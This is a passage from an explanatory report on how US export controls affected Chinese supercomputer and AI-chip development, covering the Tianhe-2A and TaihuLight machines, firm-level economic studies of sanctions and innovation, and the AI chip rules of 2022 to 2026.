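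Earlier controls may still have been part of the motive. James Lewis, a former American export control negotiator, argues in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* that Washington tried in the early 2000s to restrict China's access to fast processors, and that this led China to work harder on building its own chip industry. The timing fits Loongson, but Lewis offers no evidence from China. Chinese accounts stress security and owning the designs, especially after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013. The two explanations overlap, since a government that worries about using foreign chips in its ministries will usually also worry about losing access to them.

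The government had the money to support both domestic processors and imports. Li Jun (历, 2015) writes in *中国超算产业的发展现状与展望* that a national plan for 2006 to 2020 made supercomputing a priority. Tsay reports that central and local authorities intended to spend 4 billion yuan (about $650 million) on it between 2011 and 2015. But China still preferred American chips for its fastest machine, Tianhe-2. It planned to double the machine's performance to about 110 petaflops in 2015 by adding more of the same Intel processors.

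## What changed after the United States cut off Chinese supercomputer centres in 2015?

The United States blocked the sale of the Intel chips that Tianhe-2 needed for its upgrade but left other Chinese builders free to buy from Intel. This is as close to an experiment as anything in this history, because the builder that lost its supplier was in the same country as the others and backed by the same government.

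### The refused licence

In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to ship Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators for certain projects of Inspur, a Chinese computer maker. (An accelerator is a chip that takes over most of the arithmetic from a computer's main processors.) Intel applied and the department refused, according to Intel's statement in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*.

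On 18 February 2015 the US Department of Commerce added four institutions to the Entity List: NUDT, the military university that had designed the Tianhe machines, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) states that they were listed because NUDT had built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 with American processors and boards, and officials believed that the machines served "nuclear explosive activities", though the notice offers no evidence for this belief.

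The four institutions now needed a licence for any item covered by US export rules, but officials said they would review each application case by case. They would normally refuse applications for the seven others named in the same notice. The press did not notice the listing until April, when Burt (2015) reported in *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* that it also stopped Nvidia from selling to the four institutions.

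Most Chinese buyers could still get Intel chips. In June 2016, China had about a third of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and 91% of all 500 used Intel processors, according to slides by Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500 ranking (*International HPC Activities*). More than 100 Chinese machines must therefore have used Intel processors, even if every machine without them was Chinese.

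### Tianhe-2A

In July 2015 Lu Yutong, one of Tianhe-2's designers at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), told a conference in Frankfurt that a Chinese accelerator would replace Intel's. She said the upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, would be ready within the next year instead of by the end of 2015. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* took this as proof that the ban had sped up the development of Chinese chips. But NUDT had only announced the chip, and needed more than two years to put it into service.

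The chip, called the Matrix-2000, has 128 simple cores in four groups of 32. Each core has two arithmetic units that each work on four numbers at a time. Since each unit can multiply and add in the same step, a core finishes 16 calculations per clock tick. At 1.2 billion ticks a second, the chip peaks at about 2.46 teraflops. Intel processors run the main program and send the heavy arithmetic to the Matrix chips. NUDT also had to write an operating system for the accelerator and tools that let programmers use it.

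Dongarra, whose report HPCwire (2017) summarised, called the chip an impressive result and put it at about the level of Intel's latest accelerator. Its peak speed was twice that of the kind of Intel accelerator it replaced, but only about 70% of the latest one's. Its memory was a bigger weakness. Eight channels of standard memory can deliver at most 154 gigabytes a second, while Dongarra's slides list 181 for the older Intel accelerator and about 490 for the newer one.

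With Intel chips, the upgrade was planned to reach a peak speed of 110 petaflops by the end of 2015. In September 2017 it was about a quarter complete, and NUDT expected to finish it that November. In the June 2018 ranking, Tianhe-2A had a theoretical peak of 100.7 petaflops and scored 61.4 petaflops on Linpack. The refusal therefore delayed the Guangzhou centre's upgrade by about two years, and the finished machine was slightly slower than planned.

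The delay would look shorter if the Intel version had also been late, as large computers often are. TOP500 reported that the upgrade would use the same Intel parts as the original machine, which were already in production, so the Intel version seems unlikely to have been very late.

Tianhe-2A still used some American processors. In NUDT's 2017 plan, the Matrix chips supplied about 92% of the peak speed and Intel's Ivy Bridge processors the rest. In 2016 Dongarra had expected the main processors to be Chinese too. Tianhe-2A needed 35,584 Intel processors, about 3,600 more than Tianhe-2 had. NUDT may have had spares, obtained a licence or bought the extra processors through someone else. In 2019 the Commerce Department said that NUDT had been buying goods under another name and from four addresses not on the list.

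NUDT's accelerator probably drew on work that began before February 2015. NUDT had built the FT-64 stream processor a decade earlier, and Lu said it had long experience with digital signal processors, the type of chip the Matrix-2000 was based on. The Next Platform inferred from the promised delivery date that work must already have been under way. Dongarra counted about two years from the embargo to the finished replacement, but also noted that Lu had shown most of its features in July 2015. That was five months after the listing and eleven after the notice to Intel, which is very early for the design of a new accelerator to be largely settled. The refusal more likely moved an existing line of work into a flagship machine.

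### TaihuLight

In June 2016, while Tianhe-2A still lacked its accelerators, Sunway TaihuLight, another Chinese machine, took first place. Housed at the national supercomputing centre in Wuxi, it scored 93 petaflops on Linpack, nearly three times Tianhe-2's score, and all of its processors were Chinese. The 2015 listing did not cover the Wuxi centre, and the dates make the ban on Intel chips an unlikely cause, although many accounts present TaihuLight as China's answer to the ban.

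TaihuLight's processor, the SW26010, came from the same programme as the 16-core chip in the BlueLight supercomputer of 2011. Its designers therefore began work sometime in the five years before June 2016. If the chip was a response to the refusal, they must have started after August 2014, which left them at most 22 months to design and test it, manufacture 40,960 of them and get the whole system running. NUDT, which was certainly responding to the refusal, had installed only a quarter of its Matrix chips after 37 months.

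The money for the SW26010 also came from an older source, a state project for high-end chips and basic software that had already funded the Loongson processor. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, concluded that the embargo probably did not affect TaihuLight's timetable, because the machine was already due to get the new Sunway chips. The embargo might have sped up the last stage of the work, but it can hardly have produced the design.

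The SW26010 has 260 cores in four groups. In each group, one core manages the work and 64 smaller ones, arranged in an eight-by-eight grid, do most of the arithmetic. Each smaller core has 64 kilobytes of fast memory, and the programmer has to decide what goes into it and when. Ordinary processors have data caches, which are fast memories that automatically keep copies of recently used data. Leaving data caches out of the smaller cores frees more of the chip for arithmetic but makes more work for programmers.

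TaihuLight's main memory was slow compared with its processor, which could do about 22 calculations in the time it took to fetch one byte. Numbers in scientific programs usually take up eight bytes, so a program had to do about 180 calculations on each number it fetched to keep the processor fully busy. For Intel's latest accelerator in 2016, the figure was about 56. A program that did ten calculations on each number would reach about 6% of peak speed on TaihuLight and 18% on the Intel chip. TaihuLight also had little memory for its speed, with slightly less than Japan's K computer, which was less than a tenth as fast.

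Linpack hides this weakness because it uses each number many times. HPCG, a newer test that Dongarra helped to design, solves equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, as they are in many physical simulations. It uses each number only a few times, so it mostly measures how quickly a machine moves data. TaihuLight reached about 0.3% of its peak on this test. All large machines do badly on HPCG, but the American machines Frontier and El Capitan later reached 0.6–0.7%.

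Existing programs ran on TaihuLight, but only on the 1.5% of its cores that manage the others. Programmers had to rewrite the programs to use the remaining cores. Ten people worked on part of a climate model, which grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000. The effort was worthwhile for some users. Dongarra concluded that TaihuLight was "not just a stunt machine", and three of the six finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing, had used it.

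### The listings of 2019 and 2021

| Date | Organisations added | Licence applications |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT; centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Case by case |
| June 2019 | Sugon; three Hygon companies; Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Normally refused, now also for NUDT |
| April 2021 | Phytium; Sunway Microelectronics; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center; centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | Normally refused |

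In the Federal Register (2019), the Commerce Department named Sugon, the Jiangnan institute and NUDT as the leaders of China's effort to build an exascale computer, one that reaches an exaflops, or a thousand petaflops. It objected that Sugon, the company that grew out of the Dawning team, had publicly acknowledged military customers and that the Jiangnan institute belonged to the Chinese military. *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (Gong, 2019) reports that the Jiangnan institute had designed TaihuLight's main chips.

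Hygon, in which Sugon had a majority stake, designed server processors from American technology. In 2016 AMD licensed its Zen processor design to joint ventures with Hygon for $293 million plus royalties. Hygon's first processors, in 2018, closely resembled AMD's own. While the United States was refusing chips to NUDT, it let an American company give Sugon's group the knowledge of how to design a modern processor, which was more useful than the chips. After the listing, AMD could not pass on anything more without a licence that it had little chance of getting, but Hygon kept the designs it already had.

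Sugon could still deal with American firms, and it chose an American design over a purely Chinese one. This suggests that NUDT might well have gone on using Intel accelerators without the 2015 refusal. But the Sunway builders used Chinese processors although nobody had newly cut them off, which suggests that NUDT might have switched anyway.

In April 2021 the Commerce Department added seven Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including the centre that houses TaihuLight, the Shanghai design centre that supplied its processor, and Phytium, which sold processors derived from NUDT's work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) says the seven had bought American goods for activities that supported the Chinese military or weapons programmes. The department had not listed Phytium in 2015, so for six years the company could use foreign suppliers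 that were closed to NUDT.

Phytium designed its own chips and did not need Intel's, but it relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its most advanced processors. TSMC reportedly stopped taking new orders from Phytium within days of the listing. Chinese design teams could replace Intel's chips with their own designs, but they had no similar substitute for TSMC because China's factories were several years behind.

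*Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019), a client note from the law firm Winston & Strawn, explains how a listing can affect a factory in Taiwan. American export rules cover some foreign goods that contain a significant share of American parts or come directly from American technology or software. The rules did not then cover every chip TSMC made for a listed customer (the 2022 rules went much further), but a manufacturer with large American customers had good reason to be cautious.

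The 2015 refusal had not depended on factories in this way. NUDT told Dongarra that a Chinese factory had made the Matrix-2000, but would not say which process it used. Dongarra's slides also describe TaihuLight's processor as made in China, with 28-nanometre features. More advanced processes were already in use by 2016. Later designs needed finer features to keep up, so they depended more on foreign factories.

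### Exascale machines outside the ranking

Sunway later built an exascale machine called OceanLight, and NUDT built one called Tianhe-3. Neither has appeared in the TOP500. Outsiders learned about them mainly from scientific papers by their users, some of which competed for the Gordon Bell Prize. Unofficial reports say that OceanLight passed one exaflops on Linpack in March 2021, more than a year before Frontier became the first exascale machine in the ranking. If so, OceanLight was already running a month before the 2021 export-control listing.

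China stopped submitting its fastest machines around 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. Dongarra has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit them, and that the purpose was to avoid attention from Washington. This makes sense, because the American notice of 2015 names two machines and their builder, and a country that expects its suppliers to face sanctions has a reason to hide its successes.

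Unreported machines make it much harder to measure the effect of the later export-control listings. China had about 167 machines in the TOP500 ranking in mid-2016. It had 30 in June 2026, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), and 18 that November, when the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Most of the fall probably reflects machines that their owners did not report, though the controls could also have reduced the real number.

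At least one more large system exists. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a paper about simulating atoms, reports calculations on an exascale machine called the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer. It has 5,632 nodes, each with two 64-core processors and eight accelerators. The paper does not name the makers, and its description of the main processors would fit Hygon's designs as well as Intel's or AMD's.

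### LineShine

In June 2026 China returned to the top of the TOP500 ranking with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that scored 2.198 exaflops on Linpack. It was still first in November, when TOP500 (2026) noted that nobody had reported another big Chinese system. Its builder, the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, has been on the Entity List since 2021 as another name for the Shenzhen supercomputing centre. LineShine's chief designer is Lu Yutong, who in 2015 announced the replacement for Intel's accelerators.

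Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, says hardware development began in 2023. The machine has no separate accelerators. Each of its LX2 processors has 304 cores with built-in units for the matrix arithmetic that both AI and much scientific work require. The processor's instruction set comes from the British firm Arm, so even this machine is not entirely Chinese.

| Machine | Peak (petaflops) | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of peak |
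|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaihuLight, 2016 | 125 | 93 | 0.37 | 0.3% |
| El Capitan, 2024 | 2,740 | 1,809 | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| LineShine, 2025 | 2,736 | 2,198 | 22.0 | 0.8% |

LineShine's designers fixed much of TaihuLight's main weakness, its slow memory. They put fast memory in the same package as the LX2 processor, so it does about 15 calculations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, compared with TaihuLight's 22. LineShine also came first on the HPCG benchmark. By peak speed, it was about a year behind El Capitan, which entered the ranking in November 2024.

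LineShine came only fourth on a test that allows the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI. It reached 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that experts thought the result had more to do with Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than with its position in AI.

Nobody has confirmed who made the LX2. Tom's Hardware points to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and its 7-nanometre process, mainly because LineShine's builders could not use TSMC. If that is right, losing access to foreign factories hurt top-end supercomputers less than one might expect, since LineShine does only about 15% less work per watt than El Capitan. But a single flagship needs about 45,000 processors, and a factory that can make that many may still be unable to supply a whole country.

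Sugon also kept developing new equipment after its listing. In 2026 its new storage system ranked first in the IO500, which measures how fast supercomputers store and retrieve data, ahead of a large American system at Argonne National Laboratory. Lockwood (2026), in *ISC'26 recap*, took this as a sign that China was now building leading equipment for its own use, not just filling gaps left by export controls.

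### Acceleration or coincidence?

The 2015 refusal almost certainly brought one Chinese chip into a leading supercomputer earlier than would otherwise have happened. Tianhe-2A was going to have Intel accelerators, and after the refusal it had Chinese ones. But NUDT went two years without the upgrade, which would have added about 55 petaflops, as much as the whole of Tianhe-2.

TaihuLight more than made up for that loss nationally from mid-2016, which is probably why so many people remember the ban as having failed in little more than a year. But without the ban, China would most likely have had both TaihuLight and a faster Tianhe-2. Feldman thought Tianhe-2 would have reached nearly 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight came online.

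The refusal's influence on later policy is harder to judge. Dongarra summed up the Chinese reaction in his 2016 slides as "Anything but from the US", and reported a plan to build an exascale machine without American chips. Feldman also thought the embargo had led China to make a more concerted effort to produce its own processors. Both knew the field well and were writing soon after the event, but neither compared Chinese spending on processors before and after 2015, which would be better evidence.

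China also had other reasons to want its own processors. In March 2015, before the listing became news, Timothy Prickett Morgan of The Next Platform wrote that Chinese governments did not want chips controlled by foreign vendors, partly because they feared hidden back doors. By then the Sunway programme was on at least its fourth generation of processors. Sugon built its plans around AMD's design a year after the refusal, so the refusal is unlikely to have turned the whole country against American technology.

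The case that export controls sped up home-grown computing is stronger after 2019, when the listings covered all three leading builders. LineShine's designers began work in 2023 with hardly any legal way to buy American accelerators. Lu Yutong had been ready to use Intel accelerators in 2015, and eight of the ten fastest machines in the 2026 rankings use GPUs or similar accelerators. Without the controls, LineShine's designers might well have bought some too. They would then have had less reason to develop the LX2, and their machine would probably have been better suited to AI.

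## What do studies of firms show about export controls and innovation?

Nobody can observe what NUDT would have built if Intel had been free to supply it, so working out the effect of export controls from the history of one machine is a matter of judgement. Economists can estimate the effect better by comparing many firms that were affected by a control with others that weren't. The most thorough study of this kind found that a 2007 American rule led Chinese firms to do more research and apply for more patents. Studies of firms on the Entity List found that the firms shrank, but reached different conclusions about whether they did more research.

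### The 2007 rule

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the "China Military Catch-All Rule", which the US Commerce Department issued in June 2007. The rule covered goods with both civilian and military uses that American firms could previously sell to China without a licence. It required a licence if the seller knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. Sales to civilian buyers were still legal, but exporters risked penalties if they misjudged a customer's ties to the military, and many avoided doubtful sales.

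The 2006 draft rule covered 77 product categories, and officials dropped 18 of them after hearing objections. They mainly considered how useful each product was to the military, but also how much of it American firms exported and whether other countries sold it. About a third of the remaining 59 categories were machine tools or aircraft engines and their parts. The list included computers but not processors, and Chinese supercomputer builders kept buying Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips in these years.

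Liu and colleagues counted a firm as exposed if it had imported any of the 59 categories before 2007. They compared these firms with others that had imported at least one of the 18 dropped categories and none of the 59. Their sample covers about 10,400 manufacturers from 2000 to 2013.

The measure of exposure is rough because American export rules and customs statistics classify goods differently. The 59 customs categories include goods that the rule did not restrict, such as headphones and electric lamps.

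### How the comparison works

A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in patenting among exposed firms with the change among other firms. Comparing only exposed firms before and after 2007 would mix the rule's effect with the growth in patenting all over China, and comparing the two groups only after 2007 would miss any differences that already existed between them. Suppose the share of firms applying for patents rose from 12% to 20% among exposed firms and from 11% to 16% among the others. The estimated effect of the rule would be the exposed firms' gain of eight percentage points minus the others' gain of five, or three points.

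This is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Their research and patenting moved in parallel before 2007, which makes that more plausible.

Subsidies are the main reason to doubt this finding. American officials applied the rule to the products that mattered most to the Chinese military, and the Chinese government had its own reasons to develop those products. Its science plan for 2006 to 2020 included major projects for machine tools and large aircraft. Liu and colleagues compare firms within the same county, which removes the effect of most local policies, and account for tariffs, trade and state ownership. They do not account for national subsidies to particular industries, so these subsidies may explain some of the effect they attribute to the rule.

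### What happened to the exposed firms

| Outcome | Change relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications in restricted technologies | +65.1% |
| Patent applications in other technologies | +41.6% |
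| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

(Active inventors are the people named on a firm's patent applications in a given year.)

Suppliers in other countries did not make up for the lost American goods. The exposed firms also applied for more patents in unrelated technologies, so they seem to have adapted in many ways rather than just copying what they could no longer import.

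The 49.1% figure for R&D is inexact because it depends on the unit of money used to record spending. In a typical year before 2007, about two-thirds of the firms reported no R&D spending. To include them, Liu and colleagues used a substitute for the logarithm that can handle zeros but gives percentages that depend on the unit. The paper's coefficients imply that recording the same spending in units a thousand times smaller would raise the estimate from 49% to about 90%. The effect on the share of firms doing any R&D does not depend on the unit. The rule raised that share by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 32%, and the share applying for any patent by 2.8 points, from a base of 12%.

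The R&D result also depends on the method. When Liu and colleagues matched each exposed firm with a very similar comparison firm, the increase in R&D spending was too small to distinguish from chance, but the increase in patenting remained. Another method, which gave more weight to comparison firms with similar earlier trends, supported the increase in R&D spending but not the increase in total patents. Only the increase in patents in the restricted technologies was clear under every method.

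Chinese firms that supplied the restricted products to exposed firms more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those products, while their other patenting did not change significantly. But they started from almost nothing. Applications rose from roughly two a year per hundred suppliers to nine, or about 90 extra a year among 1,321 firms.

Liu and colleagues also had to identify these suppliers from 2014 tax records, seven years after the rule. A firm that had developed a good substitute by then was more likely to have customers among the exposed firms, and therefore to be in the sample. Firms that tried to develop one and failed are probably missing, which would make the response look stronger than it was.

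### Do more patents mean better technology?

A patent shows that someone worked on a problem and thought the result worth protecting, but the product may still be worse or more expensive than the import it replaces. The count of applications also includes utility models, a lesser type of Chinese patent granted without a full examination for novelty.

When Liu and colleagues counted only invention patents that the patent office later granted, they still found an increase after 2007. Examiners should reject an application that duplicates technology already known anywhere in the world, so the firms were probably not just copying foreign products or filing worthless claims.

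The evidence on output is less favourable. The exposed firms' sales and capital fell slightly relative to those of the comparison firms, although the drop in sales is only weakly statistically significant. If their new technology had been better than the goods they lost, sales should eventually have risen. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research made firms more productive.

The upgrade of Tianhe-2 shows how effort and performance can diverge. NUDT's Matrix-2000 chip would count as innovation by any of these measures, but a patent count would not show the two-year delay or the lag behind the frontier. That lag could grow even while Chinese firms were patenting more than ever.

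The study's data also come from manufacturing firms, nearly all of them private, whereas military and state-funded teams built China's supercomputers. The sample had too few state-owned firms to show much about them. The study therefore adds evidence that export controls can stimulate research at ordinary firms, but it can't show whether the controls led to TaihuLight.

A difference-in-differences estimate also can't show how much innovation rose in China as a whole. If exposed firms hired engineers away from comparison firms, research would rise in one group and fall in the other, and the gap between them would appear in the estimate as an effect of the rule.

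### Firms on the Entity List

The 2007 rule restricted exports of certain products, while the Entity List restricts exports of nearly all American goods to named organisations. The Entity List's effects seem to be much harsher. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58% on average, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. The losses grew over time, with revenue down by 35% in the first year and by 82% after five.

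These figures may be too high. Of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, only 149 had enough financial data to include. A listed firm can also move business to a new company that is not on the list, so some of the lost revenue may have gone to an affiliate. Albertson and colleagues could not systematically track such moves. They found no significant effect on solvency, but they included only firms with at least three years of data after listing, so any that collapsed quickly are missing.

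Albertson and colleagues cite several studies in which listed firms did more research or applied for more patents. Some of those studies measure R&D intensity, which is usually R&D spending as a share of revenue. That share can rise without extra research. For example, it more than doubles if a firm's revenue falls by 58% and its R&D budget stays the same.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no increase in R&D spending or R&D intensity among listed Chinese firms between 2015 and 2022. Firms under the strictest licensing policy did not spend significantly more on research, even though they received more financial support from the Chinese government. Perhaps the money mostly replaced lost income. If so, the subsidies may have done more to keep these firms in business than to increase innovation.

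The results for the 2007 rule and the Entity List may both be right. A firm that loses one type of import still has customers and money to look for a substitute, but it may have neither if it loses most of its American suppliers. Similarly, among supercomputer builders, NUDT replaced Intel's accelerators, but Phytium had no substitute for TSMC's factories.

### What the controls cost the suppliers

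*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, provides more recent evidence for Cray's complaint that export controls hurt American suppliers and help their competitors.

One study examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers had been added to the Entity List or two similar lists. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict. This cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all 156 suppliers about $130 billion in total. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Over the following three years, they did not find enough new customers, at home or in allied countries, to replace those they had lost.

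The American suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods to listed firms. The controls therefore gave more Chinese firms a reason to look for other suppliers than the government had intended. Listed firms kept about as many suppliers as before by replacing American ones with Chinese ones. Those Chinese suppliers gained customers they might not otherwise have won.

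The losses have not clearly reduced American innovation. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital investment, though they did not measure R&D. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared R&D spending at 30 leading chip companies from the United States and allied countries. After the United States put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, R&D spending rose by about 30% over two years at both affected and unaffected companies. After the broader chip controls of October 2022, R&D spending rose by 68% at affected companies and 27% at the others.

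The comparison shows that, in a booming market, the affected companies could lose Chinese sales and still increase their research budgets, but not that the controls caused the increase. The 2022 controls targeted advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. CSIS gives the boom as one possible explanation for the increase, along with government subsidies and the companies' strong market positions. Without the controls, their R&D might have risen even more.

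### Buying from someone else

A firm that can't buy American goods may find another foreign supplier instead of developing its own technology. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) looked for this in monthly trade data in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They compared restricted products with unrestricted ones, and exports to China with exports to other countries, before and after each of four rounds of American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment between 2020 and 2023.

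The controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139% from the European Union and 65% from Japan. American equipment exports did not change significantly.

Part of the increase may be stockpiling. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on some equipment in 2023, and Chinese buyers had good reason to order before the rules tightened. China was also building many factories for ordinary chips, which the controls did not restrict. The customs categories do not separate equipment for those factories from equipment for advanced ones, so the figures can't show how much of the equipment helped China make the chips Washington was worried about.

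Other countries had not replaced the American supply of supercomputers in the late 1990s, or of the goods restricted in 2007. Chipmaking equipment was different because European and Japanese firms were already among the leading suppliers, and their governments at first let them keep selling. Their equipment substituted for American equipment, but it also helped China make more of its own chips.

Marco Macchiavelli, one of the researchers on the New York Fed study, wrote in *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* that there was "little to no empirical evidence" on how far controls push China towards its own technology. Navin Girishankar and Matthew Borman of CSIS replied that China's drive for self-sufficiency was older than the current controls, so the important question is whether China would have advanced faster without them. The trade and supplier figures cannot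 show whether it would have.

### Cotton spinning under Napoleon's blockade

Evidence that isolation can build an industry comes from the Napoleonic Wars. In 1806 Napoleon tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. Smugglers still brought in British cotton yarn, but by longer and more expensive routes, especially to northern France. Prices in the south were less affected because its trade routes hardly changed. Juhász (2015) used this difference in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* to test whether protection from British competition helped French spinners adopt machines.

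French regions where British goods became much harder to get during the Napoleonic blockade built more spinning capacity than others. Each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of this protection led to about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. Firms in those regions were also more productive 30 years later. The published version, Juhász (2018), found that the protected regions had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not after that.

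As with the Chinese firms, comparing regions cannot by itself show that the whole country gained, because spinning may have moved north, and spinning in the south did shrink in the long run. Juhász therefore also looked at exports and found that French exports of cotton goods grew substantially after the wars, even relative to Britain's. French tariffs on British cotton still protected the home market, but exporters had to compete without that help.

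Several conditions favoured the French. Spinning machines were fairly cheap, and French manufacturers had obtained the designs and hired some English and Irish engineers. They mainly needed practice, and the blockade gave them time to get it while British yarn was expensive. In *Testing the infant-industry argument*, Smith (2018) reports that Juhász warned against applying the result directly to the present. Companies can now move technology and skilled people between countries much more easily, so a country may be able to catch up faster without protection. She also thought the argument for protecting a new industry worked only for countries behind the technological frontier.

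Until 1843, Britain banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers, and Juhász regards this ban as a barrier to the spread of the technology. In 1790, France had about 900 spinning jennies and Britain about 18,000. The ban had made it harder for French firms to learn how to spin, but French spinning grew when the blockade made British yarn expensive.

Like the Napoleonic blockade, the restrictions on Cray kept a finished foreign product from local builders' customers. CoCom's controls on chipmaking equipment were more like Britain's ban on exporting machines. Indian builders mainly faced restrictions on finished computers, while Soviet builders faced both kinds. But C-DAC's protection lasted only about four years, while the blockade protected French spinners for most of a decade and was followed by tariffs.

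## How do AI chip controls differ from the supercomputer controls?

Under the supercomputer controls, Indian builders who could not buy a Cray could still buy Intel processors. The AI chip controls leave China much less to work with. In October 2022, the United States restricted AI chips, including those that foreign factories make with American technology, and the equipment for making advanced chips. It later extended the controls to memory and to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

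### The rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened the controls several times and loosened them twice.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed to send AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China |
| October 2023 | Stricter limits on chips, more types of equipment, and licences for 43 more countries |
| December 2024 | 24 more types of equipment, plus software tools and high-bandwidth memory |
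| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing system (the AI Diffusion Rule), which BIS gave up in May without enforcing it |
| April 2025 | Restrictions on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits |
| August 2025 | H20 sales to China allowed again |
| January 2026 | Licences for the more powerful H200 considered case by case |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |

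The 2023 package closed loopholes in the first rules and aimed to stop China from buying or making certain high-end chips, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It also covered the foreign branches of Chinese companies, a requirement that another law firm, Hogan Lovells, dates to November 2023. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement still applied.

The reversals had more to do with trade talks than with computing. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the United States let H20 sales resume in exchange for easier access to Chinese critical minerals. The H200 decision followed a summit between the American and Chinese presidents and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In the 1990s, by contrast, officials raised the limits mainly because ordinary computers had reached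 those limits.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the conditions on the H200 licences. An independent American laboratory has to test each shipment, and China may get no more than half as many chips of a given type as American customers do. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

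H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. The Chinese government also would not approve large-scale imports, which left about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

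Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. This was legal until November, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (2026). BIS now takes a stricter view of some past arrangements, but Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about them contestable. BIS filed the new rule on 16 November 2026 and it took effect three days later, although BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

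As of early December 2026, the main rules are these:

- BIS normally refuses licences to send China any AI chip more powerful than the H200. It considers the H200 and weaker chips case by case.
- Sellers need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 570 chips at the 21,000 ceiling. Linked data centres count as one, and commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.
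- Data centres that were already renting out this much have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.
- AI chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence unless the buyer is an American company. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the risk of resale as the reason.
- Chip factories have to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and they now have fewer ways to show that it isn't.
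- The controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory remain in place.

### From finished machines to factories

The supercomputer controls mostly restricted complete computers, so C-DAC and NUDT could build their own from foreign processors. A Chinese company that can't buy AI chips has to turn to chip manufacture, which is also subject to export controls.

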